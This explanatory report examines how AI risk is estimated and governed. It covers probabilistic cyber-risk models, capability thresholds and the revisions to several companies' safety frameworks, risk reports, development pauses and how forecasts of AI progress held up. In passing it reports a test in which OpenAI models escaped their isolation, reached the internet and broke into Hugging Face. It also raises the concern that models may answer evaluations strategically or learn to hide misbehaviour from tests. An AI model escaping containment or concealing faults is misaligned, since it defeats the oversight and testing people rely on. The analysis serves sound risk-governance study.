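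The method is also circular. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how much help criminals would get from a model like itself, since its Cybench score, the best in the study, defined late-2025 AI. Nothing suggests that it skewed its answers, but Jackson and colleagues warn that a more capable model, more aware of being evaluated, might give biased or strategic ones. A human expert reviewed all the simulated estimates of AI's effect, which should catch absurd values but perhaps not a consistent bias.

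Analysts could also ask people fewer and broader questions. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts and forecasters considered what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite hacking tools. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small and the evidence patchy. Still, with this approach, people might estimate the harm from a given capability once a year, while testers check at each release whether the latest model provides it.

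### Deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold

A regulator cannot determine whether to act from a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose defining thresholds as probabilities of harm, because companies' current thresholds often depend only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. They propose estimating these probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item has a probability that depends on the items pointing to it. Murray and colleagues also use such networks, but mainly to follow the steps of a particular attack. Jackson and colleagues want to include defenses and other conditions that affect whether the overall risk crosses a threshold.

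The case study is phishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator will act if there is more than a 10% chance that a model adds $1 billion to yearly phishing losses. That chance depends on whether most criminals adopt the model and whether email filters keep up.

| | Filters keep up | Filters fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Most criminals adopt the model** | 10% | 40% |
| **Few criminals adopt it** | 1% | 5% |

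If there is a 50% chance that most criminals adopt the model and a 60% chance that filters keep up, and the two are independent, the overall chance is:

(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.40) + (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 12%

This is over the limit. Then new tests of the filters go well, and analysts raise to 80% the chance that filters keep up. The result falls to 9%, so the regulator would not act. A month later, reports of AI-written phishing increase sharply. If such an increase is four times as likely when most criminals have adopted the model as when they have not, the chance that most have adopted it rises from 50% to 80%, and the result rises to 13%.

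Everyone can see which evidence changed the estimate, and someone who disagrees can challenge a particular number. But two ordinary pieces of news moved the estimate across the limit and back, so a regulator would need a rule for results this close to the limit, such as acting unless the estimate is well below it.

Larger networks are harder to fill in. Two yes-or-no causes require four probabilities, and ten causes require 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, although real conflicts have many. For example, successful phishing leads companies to improve their filters, and criminals then change their methods. Analysts can represent this by repeating the network for each month, but then they must estimate many more numbers.

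### Snapshots, lower bounds and missing outcomes

Problems like these dominated a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, which Jackson and colleagues wrote up in 2026. Most current risk models show a likely attack against defenses at one moment, but attackers and defenders adapt to each other both during an attack and from month to month. Analysts can build these changes into the model, which adds uncertain inputs, or keep the model simple and revise it often. Participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

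They also noted that many models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover just some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, since the missing scenarios can only add to it, but it can't show that a risk is acceptable, which is usually what a developer wants to demonstrate before a release. Murray and colleagues' totals may not be reliable lower bounds, because assuming that defenses don't change could make the estimates for individual scenarios too high.

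The most serious problem is the lack of outcomes to test the models against. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and nobody has documented near misses well. As criminals build AI into their everyday work, it also becomes harder to estimate the baseline of attacks they would have managed without it.

Analysts can still test parts of a model. They can run trials in which some novices attempt a task with AI and others without it, then compare the difference with what the experts predicted. They can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes, or build several models on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the damage in dollars but both rank one safeguard above another, a company has some reason to prefer that safeguard. But both models could contain the same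 mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions.

Participants did not settle how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that a fixed schedule is not enough. With yearly updates, a model could be wrong for months, and in a quiet year the experts might repeat work unnecessarily. A significantly more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a surprising test result or a failed assumption should also prompt a revision. The risk model's maintainers would keep a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each. If criminals started using AI agents to make far more attempts, for example, the maintainers could find the assumption of 200 attempts a year and replace it.

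### Are the numbers worth having?

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a claim easier to challenge. Almost any result would seem to fit a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. But if an analyst predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show nothing close to that, people can look for the mistake. Numbers also help critics who disagree about the total find out whether they differ over the number of attackers, their success rate or the cost of an attack.

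The usual objection is that numbers look more precise than they are. Workshop participants worried that a detailed model built on poor data would give false confidence, and many favored simpler models that aim only for the right order of magnitude. Regulators have misused such figures before, as the reception of the Reactor Safety Study showed. Publishing the range with the estimate helps, but people tend to remember a single figure.

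One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that if experts agree on the small questions but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how the pieces fit together. Asking only the small questions would hide that disagreement, because the organizers choose how to combine the answers. The commenter expected experts to do better if researchers asked them directly about total damage, because the experts could allow for things the model leaves out, such as companies spending more on defense once their losses grow.

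The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single overall figure would not show where the risk comes from. They conceded that they did not know whether errors in combining the answers cancel out the benefit. Asking both kinds of question would be sensible, because a large gap between the experts' direct estimate and the model's total would be a warning that one of them had left something out.

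*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in December 2025, argues that a more precise estimate of the risk from AI would not change whether it is acceptable. The research organization MIRI published the piece in a series expressing authors' own views, and this author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. Oil companies sort risks into a matrix by rough likelihood and severity, and the engineer says the highest yearly risk they routinely accept from a single source is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. The engineer compares this with a median estimate of 5–10% for human extinction from AI, from a 2023 survey of AI experts. Even if that estimate is 100 times too high, the risk would be far outside anything a refinery would tolerate.

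This is a good argument for rough numbers, but the conclusion depends entirely on the survey. Putting an opinion into a risk matrix makes it easy to compare with other dangers but adds no evidence that it is right. The engineer admits the comparison is loose, since the survey figure covers a whole field and the refinery's limit covers one source for one year. According to the review, traditional methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI smarter than people, because there is no history to learn from.

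The engineer's experience suggests another reason for caution about test results. Refinery staff distinguish evident failures, such as a large leak, from hidden ones, such as an emergency valve that has stuck without anyone noticing. Developers who train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests may have fixed the problem, or they may have taught the model to conceal it. In the second case, an evident failure has become a hidden one, and an analyst who puts the improved score into a PRA would lower the estimated risk even though the problem remains.

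A refinery's managers also expect to see figures for the risk from each danger without safeguards and the residual risk with them. The difference is how much the safeguards reduce the risk. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

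## Why do AI companies rely on capability thresholds and periodic risk reports?

Most AI companies test their models for particular dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if they find one, rather than estimating how likely a catastrophe is. A company can run many of these tests quickly, whereas SaferAI said that collecting expert estimates for one kind of cyberattack takes eight weeks. A company can also commit to these safeguards before anyone has built a model that needs them.

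### If a model can, then the company must

Anthropic (2026) calls such rules "if-then" commitments. It published the first set in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model knew enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, for example, Anthropic was supposed to introduce stricter protection against the model's misuse and theft. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards models that capable would need.

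People can adopt an if-then rule without agreeing on some of the hardest questions in a risk model, such as how many terrorists would try to make a weapon or how often they would succeed. People who disagree about whether AI will ever become dangerous can still agree on what a company should do if a test shows that it has.

Anthropic also hoped that the policy would put pressure on its own staff, encourage rivals to copy it and help governments agree on when to act. The first two hopes were partly fulfilled. Anthropic adopted its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* now covers 12 companies. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

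OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal.

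### When to test again

A test result describes one model at one time, so AI companies have to repeat their tests. In their early frameworks, they tied the schedule partly to "effective compute," which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If a developer uses three times as much computing power, with methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute increases ninefold.

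OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Anthropic chose a fourfold increase or three months, whichever came first. The time limit was necessary because developers can improve a finished model with better prompts, tools and extra training.

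Anthropic also planned a safety margin by intending its tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If the company then increased effective compute fourfold before testing again, the model would still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This works only if ability grows smoothly with effective compute and the testers can predict how fast.

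In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) found that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not confidently make such predictions. Some tests had also left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and the company had finished one round three days late to improve this. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the three-month schedule had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

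The three companies no longer rely on a fixed multiple of computing power. The table compares their current rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What prompts a new assessment** | Three to six months since the last report; a public release that is significantly more capable; an internal model that poses significantly more risk | A new frontier model; new evidence about an old one | A first release outside the company; a meaningful jump in ability |
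| **Margin below the dangerous level** | No fixed figure | No fixed figure, but OpenAI has acted when it could not rule out the Critical level | Alert thresholds below the critical levels |
| **Who decides whether a change is big enough** | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

OpenAI also uses automated tests to keep up with frequent updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The alert thresholds are described in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of Google DeepMind's third framework. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its account of that framework to add "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) includes these alongside the "Critical Capability Levels" that call for its strictest measures. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier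 Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

Replacing numbers with judgment lets a rule about "meaningful" change cover cases a numerical threshold could miss, such as a model that becomes more dangerous because its developer gives it new tools. But outsiders have no way to check whether a change was meaningful, whereas they could in principle check whether effective compute had grown fourfold. Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed the industry's frameworks, add that companies' thresholds often have no safety margins, although the EU's Code of Practice asks for them. The Code's margin is supposed to allow for later improvements to the model, tests that underestimate it, and safeguards that people get around.

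### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | September 2023 | First thresholds and safety levels |
| **2.0** | October 2024 | Six months between tests instead of three; no fixed margin; a case that the model is far enough from each threshold replaces tests fixed in advance |
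| **2.1** | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI that automates AI research; no promise to prepare tests for the next safety level in advance |
| **2.2** | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| **3.0** | February 2026 | Separate lists of what Anthropic will do and what the whole industry should do; no implied promise to pause; risk reports and a safety roadmap |
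| **3.1–3.4** | April–July 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; more power for the trust that helps oversee Anthropic to request outside reviews |

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a dangerous ability in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the progress itself, and in April Anthropic chose the second meaning. Under that definition, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold is 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

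In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI did much of the research but only made up for a slowdown, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. It reasoned that the two effects might go on canceling out, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway acceleration. A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold.

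### Tests that could not settle the question

When it released version 3, Anthropic admitted that fixed capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. When a model came close to a threshold, the company could not tell whether the model had crossed it.

Biology was the clearest example. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of its quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, because a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic therefore supported a large trial with real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

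At the pace of Anthropic's 2026 releases, about one every 11 weeks, a nine-month trial would end three releases behind. If the old model gave novices a lot of help, a stronger one probably would too, so the finding would still be useful. If the old model gave them little help, the trial would be much weaker evidence about later models. Slow studies are therefore better for confirming a danger than for ruling one out, which is what a company usually needs to do before releasing a model.

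Anthropic adopted its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure they were necessary. If they were not, the company lost relatively little by adopting them. The same uncertainty would have been a much bigger problem at the next level, where the old policy called for protection that the company doubted it could provide. A study by the research organization RAND found that the highest level of security, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, is currently impossible, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

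The thresholds for automated research were also becoming hard to apply. Two weeks before it published version 3, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the first threshold. It acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

### Describing the risk instead of passing a test

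Since version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, what they can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and say where its practice has departed from the last report. The reports cover every public model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from pursuing goals Anthropic did not intend.

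At least 200 employees see the full report, and the public sees a redacted version. A report can describe the company's position as of up to 30 days before publication, so its writers can finish it without rewriting it for every late change.

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, the section on models with unintended goals rests on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The section then lists reasons the analysis could be wrong, assesses the overall risk, and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of that assessment.

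A risk report looks much like a safety case, but it does not have to reach a particular conclusion. If a safety case fails, the system is supposed to stay out of service. A company can conclude in its risk report that the risk is low, moderate or high, and the report is still complete. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 at Anthropic, thinks this makes honesty easier, because the writers do not need a particular answer to avoid a crisis. Ryan Greenblatt had recommended risk reports to AI companies for a similar reason.

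The weakness of risk reports is that a bad result does not automatically stop anything. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would have the same effect on the public as a pause. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

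A report can also go out of date as quickly as any other assessment. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within about three months of the August report. To address this, its policy requires a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, though Anthropic decides what "significantly" means.

Some of the reasoning in a risk report is meant to apply to later models too. In August, Anthropic argued that its experience with earlier models made severe hidden problems in the current ones unlikely. This argument relies on operating experience, so its strength depends on how similar the models are. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, in which case experience with earlier models would be least useful.

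### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Mature industries usually set limits on harm. For example, British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold is only a proxy for such a limit. This makes it hard to decide how strong a safeguard should be, because nobody has said how much harm it needs to prevent.

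Vague thresholds add to the problem. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's High level for biology does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a threat. The two readings differ by a factor of 10,000. If a million novices tried, a model that just met the lower threshold would help 100 of them succeed.

An AI system can cause harm before its developer puts it in the highest category. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first model that OpenAI rated as Critical, its highest category, was Astra, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*. Astra came later and took no part in the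 test, so the models that did were below that level. They could do damage partly because the test environment was weak, which a capability score would not measure.

Companies also choose which dangers get a threshold. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as limits on using its products in political campaigns. Anthropic's version 3 has no threshold for cyberattacks, although cybersecurity is one of the fields where its models have improved most visibly.

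Capability thresholds are useful despite these objections. A model that cannot do something dangerous is safe in that respect whatever the attackers are like, so a clear negative result can save a company a lot of analysis. Capability becomes a poor proxy for risk once a model has the dangerous ability, because the remaining risk depends on safeguards, attackers and defenders. Anthropic must at least discuss all of these together in its risk reports.

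### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Marginal risk is the extra risk a model adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use several baselines, including human performance, the world before a certain date, their own previous model and their rivals' models. Two companies could therefore both report a small marginal risk and mean different things.

A baseline that moves can also hide a steady rise. Suppose companies consider it acceptable for each new model to add 20% to the risk that existing models already pose. After five models, the risk is:

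1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times the original

After ten models, each 20% riskier than the last, the risk is about 6.2 times its original level, although nobody approved an increase of more than 20% at a time. At one model every 11 weeks, this would take about two years. Ziosi and colleagues compare the danger to the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly coming to the boil. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe overall, so repeated comparisons cannot push the risk up.

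Companies have a serious reason to consider marginal risk. Anthropic argues that the total danger from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the total might not fall, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. But every company can say this about the others, and each may be right that its own model adds little risk even as together they add a great deal.

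Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. If this marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the risk report, which must also explain what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI has reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

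Publishing the absolute level of risk would help outsiders only if they could compare it across reports. That requires a fixed scale, and the meaning of words like "low" can change as easily as a baseline can.

### Rules that their authors can change

All 12 companies in METR's comparison include a procedure for updating their policies. They need one because models change quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first version, language models were mostly chat programs, but now they browse the web, run code and use computers. Anthropic also needed to replace its three-month testing schedule, which turned out to be a mistake.

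In May 2025, Anthropic adopted its level 3 safeguards and removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that those safeguards had to stop. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a public model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but the company narrowed the requirement just as it had to meet it, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the change was a correction or a convenient exemption.

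Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the third version in February 2025, and it took a year. Staff objections and the need for board approval slow changes down, but the board only has to consult the company's own trust, while the owner of a nuclear plant has to ask an outside regulator before making a major change. California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, but developers still write their own frameworks.

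### Should development wait for assessment?

If an assessment takes longer than building the next model, a company can either slow down or continue with an incomplete assessment. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would slow down. The company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this commitment always had an exception. In the first version, the exception covered only an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection.

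Karnofsky argues that promising to pause unilaterally was never a good idea. He believes some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity, so the technology would arrive anyway. A pause might also fail as a warning, because a company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can persuade others that they are dangerous. He expects that if a company paused during that period, many people would think it was exaggerating the danger. He does not rule out a pause in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

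Karnofsky argues that capability thresholds put pressure on the assessors. Anthropic's staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop development, possibly for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the abilities in question or that the safeguards would be ready. He does not think his colleagues made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

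This is credible, partly because it is awkward for an insider to admit. It also implies that any rule that attaches burdensome consequences to a finding, as most safety regulation does, gives people a reason to avoid the finding. Other industries usually respond by keeping the consequences and having someone independent make the judgment, whereas Anthropic mostly removed the consequences and let its own staff continue to judge. Its policy requires an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The company says it is trying to make such reviews routine.

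Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of goals that Karnofsky calls ambitious but achievable. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. Staff evidently act on such goals, but Anthropic chose this one because it expected to succeed, so meeting it does not show that the safeguards are keeping pace with the models.

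The company still promises to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it does not. Neither condition seems likely to hold while several companies are close in capability and know little about one another's unreleased models.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and that saying so is better than leaving in place a promise it would break. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that rivals will drop their own commitments without adding risk reports. In their view, Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and it should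 campaign harder for regulation if it believes only governments can solve the problem.

The argument became more urgent in November 2026, when Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. The new policy allowed Anthropic to carry on. Karnofsky had written in February that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at about this stage, and that he saw no realistic way to achieve it in time without a pause or something close to one.

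On November 18 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the statement's central charge, that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signers, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark.

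Critics have a different view of what rivals respond to. Karnofsky takes the race as given and asks what one company should do in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic helps cause the race, because competing to build the most powerful models encourages others to compete too. He thinks it could set an example of good safety practice from second place. If he is right, a company would lose less by slowing down than Karnofsky assumes, because its rivals would also feel less pressure to hurry. Neither has much direct evidence, since no leading company has stopped for long enough to show how its rivals would respond.

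Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended its approach that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. He proposes principles for legislation, lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken toward them, and says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He had made a similar case in October to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed the weakened policy among his complaints. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei's examples included strict biology filters, support for California's SB 53 and a delay to the model Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he suspects that Anthropic had little alternative in several cases. The choices show that the company will sometimes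 give up money for safety, but they do not commit it to waiting when an assessment is unfinished, which is what the critics want.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported pausing some of its model development. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model. Without waiting for proof, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, reported that OpenAI had stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. The company had also put its largest planned run of that type on hold while it looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It had extended its monitoring as well, which used roughly 20% as much computing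 power as running the monitored models.

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said its safeguards were good enough for release. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like this. A two-week pause is weak evidence against his prediction, especially as the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI another reason to stop. It does show that a threshold can lead a company to act on an uncertain result, at least when the delay is short. But 25 days is much shorter than a laboratory trial. If a company had to finish a nine-month trial on each model before releasing the next, it would release about four models in three years, compared with about 14 at Anthropic's 2026 pace.

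## How have AI risk estimates and forecasts held up as capabilities rose?

The faster AI models improve, the sooner an assessment of the previous model goes out of date. Researchers measure the pace of improvement mainly by the length of the tasks that models can complete and by combined scores on many tests.

### Two measures of progress

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a given model fails half the time. In March 2025 it found that this length, which it calls the time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At the end of 2024 the best model, OpenAI's o1, had a time horizon of 41 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). A year later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 53 minutes. That is a doubling about every six months.

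The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on which model comes last in the series. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which came out at about the same time. Ending the series with Opus 4.5 cuts the doubling time to just over four months. According to the article, however, the test covers only 14 samples, and METR thought the top of its range for Opus 4.5, more than 20 hours, was probably noise.

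A model's time horizon also depends on how often it has to succeed. If Opus 4.5 has to succeed 80% of the time, its time horizon falls to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. An attacker who can keep trying may accept a model that fails half the time, but a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs the higher success rate. An assessor could therefore see fast progress toward one danger and almost none toward another in the same results.

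Progress in 2025 was too fast for yearly assessments. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, came out in January 2025 and was updated that October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, report that between the two, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. Developers made such gains largely without bigger training runs, so a rule requiring new tests only after a large increase in training compute could have missed them.

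The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can continue the series after models have solved a particular test. Anthropic keeps its own version that includes unreleased models. In a study of Anthropic's research published on November 5, 2026, METR used this version and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

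Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index favors tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

People also disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026 and scored well above the earlier trend. It reportedly belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, so the jump could have been a one-time gain from size, after which progress would return to its old pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), accepts that the scores of public models fit this view, since they show a step at Mythos and otherwise much the same slope.

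The unreleased models suggest that Mythos was not a one-off. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and adding the latest internal results raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An assessor estimating how long a safety margin will last could return to the old doubling time only if Mythos had been a one-off.

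### Forecasts and outcomes

The writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts, and his own, with what had happened by October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events). The table draws on Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

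| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems** | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| **Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Time horizon at 80% success** | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
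| **Share of work tasks done with AI's help** | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| **Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic** | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **AI solves a famous open math problem** | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The largest error in the table came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

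Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. Events have also moved at only 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario followed the course its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Even so, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up of research at Anthropic is also several months ahead of the scenario. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

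Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate how quickly models' capabilities would improve and still be right about how much the world would change. A risk assessment needs forecasts of both capabilities and their effects.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, even though it looks trivial. At the same pace, the score would next rise to roughly 8% and then 15%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

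Most of the six misses in the table follow from one trend that was faster than people assumed, much as one tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they should not be counted as six separate pieces of evidence. They show clearly that forecasters in 2025 underrated this trend, but they are weaker evidence that forecasters will always underestimate progress. The tests in the table also have answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved especially fast at such tasks.

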